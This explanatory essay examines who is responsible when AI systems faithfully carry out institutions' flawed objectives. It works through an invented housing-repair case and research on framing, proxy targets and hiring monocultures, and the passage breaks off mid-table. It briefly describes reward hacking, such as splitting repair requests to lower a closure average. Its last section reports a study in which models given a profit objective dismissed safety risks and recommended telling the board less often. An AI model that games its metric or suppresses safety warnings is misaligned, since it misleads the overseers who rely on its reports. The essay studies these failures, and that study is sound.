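# Who bears responsibility when AI faithfully carries out an institution's flawed decision frame

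## What is a decision frame, and what does it mean for an AI to follow it faithfully?

A decision frame is the set of choices an institution makes before it looks at any individual case: what the problem is, which options are open, what quantity counts as success, what evidence staff may accept, and where the thresholds lie. Councils, hospitals, banks and benefit agencies work inside such frames and increasingly hand that work to AI systems. A wrong frame can do harm even when every step inside it is correct, and that kind of harm is a frame error.

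People who investigate a bad outcome from an AI system tend to look first for a fault in the system, such as a bug, a gap in the training data, or a misread document. If the error was in the institution's decision frame, they won't find one, because the system did what the institution told it to do. Somebody may still have to answer for the result, but it is not obvious who.

### A housing office and its repairs

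In an invented case, a city housing office buys an AI system to manage its long queue of repair requests. The system reads each request, picks a job from the office's list, books a contractor, and closes the request when the contractor confirms the work is finished. The office gives it one objective, to minimise the average number of days between request and closure.

A tenant reports mould on a bedroom wall. The menu offers "clean and repaint", which takes three days, and "survey and trace the source", which takes forty. The system books the repaint. The contractor does a decent job and the request closes on day three. Two months later the damp, which comes from a cracked gutter, is back. The tenant reports it again, and the system treats the new request the same way.

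Suppose the office also handles 100 ordinary repairs that year, averaging five days each. If the system sends the surveyor and someone mends the gutter, the office adds one request of forty days and its average rises to about 5.3 days. If the system repaints the wall six times, the office adds six requests of three days each and its average falls to about 4.9 days, which is better than if the flat had never been damp.

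Four parties matter here. The builder is the company that made and sold the system. The deployer is the housing office, which runs it under its own authority. The user is the repairs officer who signs off the daily list of closures. The affected person is the tenant, who neither uses the system nor signs off the closures.

Real landlords use similar measures. Under the Regulator of Social Housing's *Tenant Satisfaction Measures FAQs* (2026), landlords in England must publish the share of repairs they complete within their own target times. The time runs from the tenant's report of the defect to the completion date "as confirmed by the contractor/operative". The regulator considered measuring average days but preferred this measure as more robust and transparent. It also requires tenant surveys, so the repair figure is not the only measure. Still, a repaint finished within the target time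 counts as completed on time even if it fails two months later.

The example of returning damp is realistic, and the same mistake can happen without an AI. In October 2024 the Housing Ombudsman, England's complaints body for tenants, published *Ombudsman shares over 100 severe maladministration cases on damp and mould* (2024). According to Local Government Lawyer, landlords in some of the ombudsman's cases had recorded repairs as complete while the problem remained, and had closed cases without a follow-up inspection.

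### Malfunction, gaming and frame error

The housing system could fail in three different ways. First, it could malfunction, for example by reading "the damp is no better" as "the damp is better" and closing the request without a visit. Anyone who compares the tenant's message with the action can see the error, and an engineer can correct it.

It could also game its objective. For example, it could learn to split one boiler repair into five small requests, four of which close within the hour, and so lower the average. AI researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as the discovery of "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". This can happen because the scoring rule is flawed, or because the environment contains a loophole even though the rule is reasonable.

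In the mould case, the system reads the repair request correctly, chooses a job from the office's list, sends a competent contractor and closes the request according to the office's own definition. The office's instructions were wrong because it asked for quick closures when it needed dry walls. This is frame-following, which means pursuing an objective as given without checking whether it serves the purpose behind it. A diligent human clerk with the same instructions would have left the tenant with the same mould. Imagining a clerk in the system's place is a fair test of whether a harm comes from the frame.

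Gaming is harder to distinguish from frame error than malfunction is. *AI Finds A Way* classes as reward hacking some behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules but conflicts with the underlying goal, and a strict reader could include the six repaints. The difference is that gaming is "unintended". The head of repairs would object that nobody meant a boiler job to be split five ways, but would see one closed request for a clean and a repaint as the procedure working. Emory University's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, a page presenting the views of the finance professor Wei Jiang, begins with a team that asked an AI for a railway network with the least risk of collisions. The AI stopped all the trains. That failure is obvious, but frame errors can last for years because each output looks acceptable to the people who set the frame.

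Technical work on AI safety has terms for part of this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, traces misalignment to specification gaming and to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an unintended goal that happened to fit its training data. On that account, both are properties of the AI system, whereas the housing office's error lies in the setting where the system is used. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) comes closer to describing that error. It distinguishes specification, which defines the behaviour people want, from validation, which checks that the specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. The housing office gave the system a clear specification but never checked whether it met those needs.

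A gap between the measure and the purpose does not by itself prove a frame error. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point with two scores for any policy π: G_H(π), its value by the objective people actually hold, and G_S(π), its value by the criterion they gave the system. The two scores will almost never be equal, but for the housing office the gap matters only if they rank the options differently. For a broken lock the rankings agree, because the quickest way to close the job is to mend the lock. For damp with a hidden source, a repaint scores higher than a survey on G_S but lower on G_H. An office that tested its system only on locks and taps would miss this difference.

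Jiang's argument also suggests why this kind of obedience is hard to govern. Companies and courts have long used fiduciary duties, pay incentives and disclosure rules to deal with agents who pursue their own interests at the expense of the people they act for. These measures depend on the agent having motives, but a system that carries out a poor instruction exactly has no self-interest to restrain. It might in principle question the instruction, and researchers have begun to test whether current models do.

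### How the formulation of a choice steers it

The term "decision frame" comes from psychology, where it has a narrower meaning. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used it to mean a decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice. They argued that this conception depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the decision-maker's norms and habits.

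Their best-known experiment asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes worded as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option, although the programmes were the same in both versions. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost carries less weight than the one before. This leads people to take a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss.

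Another of their problems bears more directly on the damp flat. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were the most popular pair, chosen by 73 percent. Together they give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3 percent chose, gives the same chances of winning $250 or losing $750, so people who choose it do better whether they win or lose. When a different group of 86 people saw the sums already combined, all of them picked the better pair. The first group had treated two decisions that belonged together as separate. The housing office does the same when it opens a new request each time the damp returns, so six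 three-day jobs that are each sensible can add up to a bad year.

The participants were mostly students answering short questionnaires, although a version of the paired problem with real money gave a similar pattern. In the disease problem, the two wordings describe identical outcomes, so the reversal is an inconsistency. An institution's frame usually does more than reword the choice. Once the office counts closures instead of dry walls, it stops tracking some outcomes at all. The experiments therefore support only the claim that how a choice is set up can change the answer even when the facts stay fixed. They don't estimate how often institutions set up their choices badly.

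If the way a choice is set up affects what people decide, it matters who sets it up. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) use the term "choice architect" for the person who creates the environment in which others decide, and they list defaults among the architect's tools. In Thaler and Sunstein's stock example, a school cafeteria has to put its food in some order, and the order affects what pupils take. They argue that the manager may as well choose an order that is good for the pupils.

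Critics accept that every arrangement has some influence, but they see a moral difference between an environment nobody designed for effect and one that somebody designed to steer people. In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) concede that paternalism and nudging are both avoidable, and that the mere fact that surroundings influence people is trivial. They defend the narrower claim that a manager who can reliably predict the effects of each arrangement, including the existing one, controls those effects whichever one they choose. In one of their cases, staff happen to lay out food in a certain way without understanding the effects, and a new manager who does understand them leaves the layout alone. They argue that this manager is in the same moral position as one who had designed the layout. The argument is stronger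 for something built from scratch, because there is no existing arrangement to leave alone.

Ivanković and Moles ask when it is permissible to steer people, so using their argument to assign blame extends it, though the extension seems reasonable. A repair system needs some definition of "closed" to run, and somebody at the office, or at the company that configured the software, supplied it. The frame has an author in that sense. But they also distinguish control over an environment from control over its effects, which requires being able to predict them. The official who wrote the target may have controlled only the environment, because the effects may not have been predictable then. A successor who inherits the target, reads the file of repeat requests and changes nothing controls the effects as well.

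### How organisations set their frames

Committees write most institutional frames, and the evidence is mixed on whether a group will catch a slanted formulation that a single person would miss. Milch, Weber and colleagues (2009), in *From individual preference construction to group decisions*, gave a version of the disease problem to existing groups from campus organisations and work teams, and found a framing effect similar to the one in individuals. Of the two earlier studies they discuss at length, one found that discussion weakened the effect. The other found that discussion could strengthen it when members had already considered the problem alone in the same wording, so circulating the papers before the meeting, as most organisations do, may not help.

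Paul Nutt's work is the largest body of evidence here on decisions in working organisations. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) reported on 356 decisions by senior managers in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada, about a quarter of them public agencies. Nutt interviewed key participants, classified how each manager had set the direction at the start, and followed each decision for two years to see whether the organisation still used the result.

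| How managers set the direction | Decisions | Share of all decisions | In full use after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began with a ready-made idea | 131 | 37% | 42% |
| Analysed a problem to find a remedy | 92 | 26% | 44% |
| Set an objective and left the means open | 107 | 30% | 58% |
| Intervened: showed that performance fell short of comparable organisations, then sought options | 26 | 7% | 92% |

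Starting with a ready-made idea was the most common approach but had the lowest rate of full use. Intervention, the rarest approach, had the highest. Analysing a problem did only slightly better than starting with an idea. One of Nutt's cases closely resembles the housing office. The Ohio Department of Claims had a growing backlog of appeals over social security benefits. Its director and staff analysed how they handled claims and began to pool similar ones for mass processing, but the backlog kept growing until a claim took a year. The director then discovered by chance that the problem was the number of claims, not how staff processed them. A loophole in the legislation had accidentally loosened the eligibility rules, and the legislature closed it.

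Nutt's main measure of success was whether the organisation put a decision to use and kept using it, so his percentages don't show whether the decisions were good. A merger counted as a success if the companies completed it, and the housing office's repair system, still running after two years, would count as one too. The links he found are also correlations. Managers chose their own approach, and those who intervened may have had easier problems or more authority. Intervention as Nutt describes it includes a lot of networking with key people, which would help even a bad decision survive, and the 92 percent figure rests on only 26 cases. *Investigating the Success of Decision Making Processes* (Nutt, 2008) analysed 202 decisions and found that a process of discovery was more successful than imposing a ready-made idea at every level of urgency, importance, resources and initial support. That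 makes a few rival explanations less likely, though the study was not an experiment.

The housing office set an objective, which is one of the better tactics in the table. But Nutt's advice works when people remain free to look for other ways to reach the result, and when the objective names the result that somebody wants. An AI system with a fixed set of options and the wrong number to minimise meets neither condition. It is fair to conclude from his work that organisations often commit early to a solution or a diagnosis, and that many of those commitments do not last. Managers developed more than one option in fewer than one in five decisions.

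### From a vague goal to a target variable

Institutions that use machine learning have to choose a target variable, a measurable quantity for the system to predict or improve, which is a step Nutt's managers did not face. Institutions rarely begin with such a variable. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how a large American firm looked for one. One of the two researchers worked there as a data scientist for six months and conducted more than 50 interviews.

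The project belonged to CarCorp, a subsidiary that collected details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold those details to car dealers as "leads". The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying. Staff had no settled definition of quality. Some thought it depended on salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was one a dealer could finance. Dealers had different rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to say yes.

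That task required records of past approvals, which few dealers shared because they had little reason to. The team turned to credit scores instead, but it had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges whose boundaries varied by supplier. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile the ranges, the business analysts proposed a single cut-off at 500, because market research and some word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of getting a loan. This made most of the inconsistencies between ranges irrelevant. The team's goal had changed from improving lead quality to predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500.

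Each substitution made sense at the time, because the team was short of data and could not tell whether better data was worth its price without buying it first. Passi and Barocas saw no explicit debate about the ethics of these choices, yet the versions would have treated people differently. The matching version gave almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, while the cut-off version might have kept a person with a score of 480 from ever reaching one, even though dealers had perhaps financed such people before. Passi and Barocas do not call the matching version fairer, since it would also have reproduced any prejudices in the dealers' past choices. They argue that the team made a decision with real consequences for borrowers as a by-product of tidying data.

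CarCorp halted the project and never used the model, whose predictions near the cut-off were little better than a coin toss. The case therefore shows how a frame forms, but not the harm that follows. It is also only one project at one firm, although the two researchers report similar dynamics in several of the firm's other projects. A better-known case, the American health algorithm that relied on medical spending as a proxy for medical need, was used on patients.

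The account also helps explain why a technical audit can miss a frame error. Developers test a model against the target they chose. Even if CarCorp's model had been excellent, its accuracy figure would have measured only how well it predicted credit scores, not whether credit scores were the right thing to predict. By the time anyone read that figure, the analysts who proposed the cut-off might well have moved on to other work.

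### What it means to be responsible

People who seem to disagree about who is responsible for the tenant's mould are sometimes using "responsible" in different senses. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. It covers anyone or anything that is a cause of the outcome, even if there are other or more important causes. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The target, the menu, the software, the officer's signature and the cracked gutter all meet this test. Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as an officer's task of checking the closure list or a landlord's legal duty to keep homes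 in repair. Legal responsibility is liability to be punished or to pay compensation. A person who is morally responsible for what happened can owe an explanation for it and may deserve blame.

An AI system can be a cause and have tasks. On the standard view, which Porter and colleagues share, it cannot have duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Institutions can have duties and deserve blame, and the law already treats them as persons. So the repair software is part of the explanation for why the mould came back, but any blame must fall on the people and organisations around it.

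Porter and colleagues hold that a person who helped to cause a harm is to blame only if they also had control, meaning they could practically have chosen otherwise, knew or could have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. Philosophers and lawyers dispute the details, but they usually require knowledge, control and a duty to act.

In the housing office case, no one has both a full view of the problem and the power to fix it. The repairs officer sees the same address on the list for the fourth time but can't change the target. The head of housing could change it in an afternoon, but sees a monthly average that keeps improving. The builder's engineers know that their system will favour whatever closes fastest, but they have never seen the menu's effect on a damp wall. The tenant knows the damp best but has no control over the target or the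 system.

Role responsibility mostly concerns what a person ought to do from now on, whereas blame, liability and causation concern something that has already happened. A review duty is a role responsibility to examine the frame itself, as well as single outputs, and to act on any problems found. Under the criteria Porter and colleagues offer, a fair duty of this sort should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An instruction to "watch for problems" fails at least two of these criteria when it is given to an officer whose own appraisal depends on the average closing time.

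The two directions are connected, because someone who has a duty now can later be blamed for neglecting it. If the office had made one person responsible for reading repeat requests from the same address, that person would clearly be at fault for saying nothing after the fourth repaint. If nobody has that job, the tenant must rely on the general standard of care and argue that any reasonable landlord would have sent someone to look at the gutter.

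## How does AI turn one flaw in a frame into a systematic error?

The AI system can change how many tenants the repair office's error affects and how long the office keeps making it, even though the system did not create the error.

### Why more judgments do not cancel a bad rule

Suppose the office asks several officers to estimate how many days a damp wall needs. Each estimate is off by a shared amount b, which comes from the office's rules, plus a personal error that averages zero and has variance s². If the personal errors are independent, the average of n estimates has an expected squared error of

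b² + s²/n

Suppose the rules lead every officer to guess 20 days too low, and personal errors have a standard deviation of 10 days. One officer's expected squared error is 400 + 100 = 500. For the average of ten officers it is 410, and for a hundred it is 401. Adding more officers never brings it below 400, because they all work from the same rules.

The formula assumes that the officers' personal errors are unrelated. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the second term becomes s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). A hundred copies of one AI model that always give the same answer have errors with ρ = 1, so asking all of them is no better than asking one, and the error stays at 500. Any quirk of that model then behaves like a second shared bias, added to the frame's.

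Volume has a similar effect on an institution's yearly totals. Over n separate cases, the total error from the bias grows in proportion to n, but the typical total from independent random errors grows only with the square root of n. At 10,000 cases, the bias adds up to 10,000 times b, and the random errors typically add up to about 100 times s. Random errors cancel only in the totals, so a tenant who gets no visit because of a slip is not helped when another tenant gets an unnecessary one.

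### The repair office at 10,000 requests a year

The following numbers are invented. The housing office receives 10,000 repair requests a year, and its rule leads to 5 percent of them (500) being wrongly closed, for example when damp is painted over although its source is hidden. When officers work through the list by hand, they catch 60 percent of these cases, perhaps because they recognise an address, and quietly book a surveyor instead. The AI system that replaces the officers catches 5 percent of them.

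| Who applies the rule | Wrong closures a year, one office | Wrong closures a year, five such offices | Cases caught, one office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who catch 60% | 200 | 1,000 | 300 |
| AI system that catches 5% | 475 | 2,375 | 25 |

The rule is the same in both rows. The rise from 200 to 475 comes entirely from lost discretion, and the rise from 475 to 2,375 comes from five offices using the same set-up. If faster processing also lets the first office handle another 10,000 requests of the same kind, its count doubles to 950. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically issued welfare debts based on averaged income, is a well-known example of that kind of growth.

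Consistency also changes the odds for an individual tenant. If a tenant reports damp three times to three different officers, and each has a 60 percent chance of catching the problem, the chance that all three miss it and order a repaint is only 6.4 percent. An AI system that applies the same rule to the same facts will probably repeat its first answer.

The 60 percent figure matters a great deal, and real staff may do better or worse. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that front-line staff who disagree with a system's goals might ignore it. They also cite a large trial in which caseworkers mostly ignored a tool's suggestions about which employment programme would help a jobseeker most. Staff with discretion can therefore block good advice as well as bad rules.

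Correcting an algorithm's rankings also takes time. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied job applications screened by algorithms from one company, pymetrics. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to review by hand. The researchers cite earlier work on smaller pools, in which 18 to 31 percent of applicants ranked in the bottom half could still reach the shortlist. A recruiter with thousands of applications has little chance to shortlist low-ranked applicants this way.

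### Medical spending as a stand-in for need

The best-documented real case is a health algorithm that used medical spending as a proxy for need. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' costs and medical records. American health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

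The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex needs extra nursing attention and primary care appointments. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

The algorithm was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted their total medical spending in the coming year. It predicted spending well for both Black and White patients, and it did not use race as an input. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, actual spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Near the middle of the range, the averages were $5,147 and $4,995. An auditor who compared predicted with actual spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

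Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Yearly costs were $1,801 lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill Black patients were. The researchers point to reasons for the lower costs such as transport and work barriers, patients' mistrust of the health system, and doctors' biases.

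To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a list without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the patients automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

That simulation used patients' recorded conditions, which a working algorithm would have to predict. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total costs and 26.7 percent in the model that predicted active chronic conditions. The share almost doubled, though the change was smaller than in the simulation. The second model's highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared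 with 16.5 percent for the first, which makes it noticeably worse for a hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the inputs and the training process but replacing the target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This change cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, which is strong evidence that most of the harm came from the target.

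The doctors could have corrected some of the error, but they corrected little. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, which is not significantly different in statistical terms. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within the same score bands would have given 26.9 percent. The doctors closed about a tenth of the gap between random selection and selection by predicted health, which is closer to the invented AI's 5 percent than to the invented officers' 60. But they were working with the algorithm's scores, so this does not show how they would have chosen patients without it.

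Cost was a defensible target because the programme partly aimed to save money and sicker patients cost more on average. The Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by how well algorithms predicted cost when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms of this kind. A hospital that used that evaluation to compare products would have been choosing among products that shared the same frame.

### What has happened to such products since

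Soon after the study appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm. They told it to stop using the tool or produce evidence against the findings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. In a statement on the study, UnitedHealth welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost" and added that the score was only one input alongside the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The model did predict cost accurately, but the criticism was that cost was the wrong target. The score was also only one input, but the enrolment figures show that doctors' knowledge had changed the result little.

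The manufacturer and the researchers planned to build a better target into a later version. Whether or not they did, care programmes in Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, still typically choose patients by predicted cost or predicted hospital use, according to *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026). Sellers also advertise newer tools by how well they identify high-cost patients. The headline result in Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* (2025) is that AI models found 41 percent of these patients, against 29 percent for traditional methods.

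Sheth and colleagues tested a different target among 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by their predicted risk of a hospital or emergency visit. The other switched to ranking them by how much the programme would reduce that risk. The second group had 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months than the first (a member-month is one patient enrolled for one month). The clinics were not randomly assigned, and some of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme. Both groups also began with the 30 percent of patients at highest predicted risk, so a sick person who rarely reached a hospital could have been left off the list under either method.

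Other work supports the change of target, but with limits. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a measure of how much groups of patients differ. Black and White patients ranked as high-risk differed significantly when the ranking used total costs, but not when it used chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the groups differed under every target tested. Milliman tested two of its own risk models for Medicare, the public scheme mainly for older people, and found no indication of racial bias. Although Milliman sells these models, its result is a reason not to assume that every cost-related model has the same flaw.

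### One product in many institutions

Hospitals often get predictive AI from the company that supplies their patient records system. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71 percent of American hospitals in their survey used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 80 percent used models from their records supplier. Among hospitals with the market-leading supplier, 90 percent used predictive AI, compared with 50 percent of the rest.

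A flaw in a widely supplied model can reach many hospitals before anyone tests for it. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. When researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. The problem was poor prediction, not a frame error, but the review's explanation applies to both. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a model performs across a population.

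The hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues gives the most direct evidence of correlated decisions across institutions. It covers about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a single company trained a model for each employer to recognise people who played like a group of at least 50 current employees in the role. Each model in effect selected for resemblance to existing staff. If those staff were a poor guide to who could do the job, the employer's frame would have been flawed however well the model learned the pattern.

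Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendation from the algorithms, more than independent decisions would have produced. Some of the overlap in rejections arose because 42 models served more than one employer, but few people applied to two employers that used the same model. Most of it came from different models evaluating the same stored game results in similar ways. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The rejections there followed the pattern expected from independent decisions.

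The two datasets differ in the kinds of jobs, the countries and the stage of hiring, so the comparison cannot establish that the shared supplier caused the difference. The researchers also did not measure whether the rejected applicants would have done the work well. When they ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But an applicant needed to try 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

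Buying from different suppliers may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. That figure would have been about 0.3 percent (0.75 to the 20th power) if the rankings had been unrelated, and 75 percent if all the firms had used the same ranking. In the formula's terms, ρ was well above zero for the different models. The simulation did not consider who was suited to the job, though, so some of the shared rejections may have been correct.

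### How past decisions come to support the frame

An institution usually judges its frame by its own records, which contain the results of earlier decisions. In the invented housing office, the officers catch 300 bad closures a year and send surveyors, who find a hidden cause of damp in each case. The AI system catches 25. The office now makes more than twice as many wrong closures but has a twelfth as many survey reports showing a problem with the rule. Its log lists the other 475 cases as completed repaints. If the supplier later trains a new version on that log, the new version will learn to treat damp by repainting.

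Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe the same problem in hiring. If the first few recruiters scroll past a person's profile, a platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and stop showing the profile, so the person can't prove the estimate wrong. Hedden and Raghavan compare the platform to a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler learns only about the machines they play, so if they always play the one that looks best so far, they may never discover a better one.

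Some algorithms avoid this by giving extra weight to options that little is known about. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a large company's hiring data in which such an algorithm chose a more diverse set of candidates than algorithms that picked those with the highest estimates. They doubt that many institutions will use this approach, because today's user bears the downside of an uncertain choice while later users get most of the benefit. The housing office has the same reason to avoid exploring, since each exploratory survey adds forty days to its monthly figures.

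Sometimes the data depend on where an institution chooses to look. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups. If police send more officers where predicted crime is high, they will probably record more crime there, and the new data will appear to confirm the predictions.

### Whether an algorithm is easier to correct than a workforce

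People also share errors, and theirs can be harder to fix. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent, so the judgments of a thousand managers are not independent. An institution can read, test and replace a written target more easily than it can identify and change its staff's habits. In Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, Obermeyer and co-authors argue that biased algorithms may sometimes be easier to fix than biased humans, and that an auditor can test an algorithm from its scores alone. The 84 percent reduction supports them, since getting a similar change from thousands of doctors would have taken much longer, if it had worked at all.

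The fair comparison for an AI system is what the institution would do without it. Liu and colleagues call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term they take from research on housing vouchers. That research found that the manual priority rules loosely mixed values such as local ties, health needs and old ideas about who deserves help, with no single written objective that a critic could examine. Replacing such rules with an explicit target may introduce a frame error, but it may also expose an existing one.

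Theorists disagree about how much harm shared algorithms do. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each institution and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Raghavan and Hedden now argue that the danger is smaller than critics suppose. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many do, and that firms limit the damage when they are free to seek their own information. In their simulations, one algorithm that averaged many separate estimates chose better candidates than the separate algorithms did.

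These arguments apply only partly to frame errors. In the simulations, each estimate equals a candidate's true value plus random noise that averages zero, so the b in the formula is zero. Averaging works well there because noise is the only error. If every estimate measures the wrong quantity, so does the average. The point about fixed numbers applies to the hospital programme, which had limited places, but not to the repair office, where a survey for one tenant need not take anything from another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when each decision depends on a fixed threshold rather than competition for places, a person is more likely to succeed somewhere if the deciders use different algorithms.

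In the invented office, the AI system adds 275 wrong closures a year because it catches fewer of the rule's mistakes. But it may avoid slips that tired officers make on the other 9,500 requests, such as closing the wrong job. If it avoids slips on more than 2.9 percent of them, it makes fewer errors overall. If there were fewer slips to avoid, or officers were better at bending the rule, the added errors would outweigh the benefit. Counting all errors as equal favours the AI system, because a tenant affected by a random slip can report the problem again with a good chance of a better answer.

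The time it takes to find the flaw matters just as much. An AI office that makes 475 wrong closures a year and corrects its rule after one year does less harm than a staffed office that makes 200 a year for three years. At these rates, the AI office does less harm only if it finds the flaw in less than about 42 percent of the time the staffed office would take. It might well do so, because the AI system leaves a complete log, while officers who quietly fix bad cases also hide the problem from the head of repairs. But the log helps only if somebody compares it with something outside the frame, such as damp readings taken months later. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the error because they had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs. Before that, according to the Brookings article, the algorithm had reached "massive scale" without its makers, purchasers or regulators noticing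 the error.

In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 57 percent of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 checked all or most of their models for bias, up from 44 percent a year earlier. The hospitals reported this themselves, and the figure does not show what they tested against. Tests can also miss harm when they pool results. Across all positions in the hiring data, the algorithms recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, and the ratio of those rates passes the usual American test for discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at positions separately, about one in ten failed the test for Black applicants.

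## Do current AI models question the frame they are given?

A language model can in principle question the objective it is given, because it produces text. The hospital algorithm that ranked patients by predicted spending produced only scores, so its output could not include a warning that spending was the wrong target. If the housing office ran its repair queue on a language model, the model could read the third report of damp from the same flat and add a note for the head of repairs that repainting was not working. Researchers have tested whether current models raise such objections, mostly in simulated offices, and the results depend heavily on the model.

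### A profit instruction and three safety documents

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) measured how adding one paragraph about profit changes how models handle safety warnings. Each model played a financial assistant at Meridian, a fictional maker of household cleaning products. The assistant read one document, listed its findings with a severity rating, and filled in a yes-or-no field on whether the board needed to know. Its instructions included seven company policies, one of which called for telling the board about safety trends that could foreshadow a serious incident.

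Each of the three documents contained a warning sign and a reassuring comment from an in-house expert. In one, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that the company reported accidents to the board only when there were five or more. In another, near-misses were several times as frequent on the third shift as on the other shifts, which the plant's safety manager attributed to a strong reporting culture. In the third, a bathroom cleaner's eye-irritation score was on the boundary between two hazard classes, and the regulatory manager argued for the milder one.

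The baseline instructions gave no overall objective. A second version made profitability the primary objective and warned against both escalating routine matters and missing real risks. A third version also spelled out the costs of each mistake. Each of the eight models responded to each of three documents 50 times under each version, for a total of 3,600 trials. A panel of three language models, one of which was also being tested, then judged whether each answer was cautious, neutral or risk-dismissing.

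| Measure | No objective | Profit objective | Profit objective, with the costs of both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Risk-dismissing answers, compared with no objective | n/a | +6.8 points | +5.4 points |
| Acknowledged the risk, then dismissed it on financial grounds | 6.4% | 11.9% | 11.2% |

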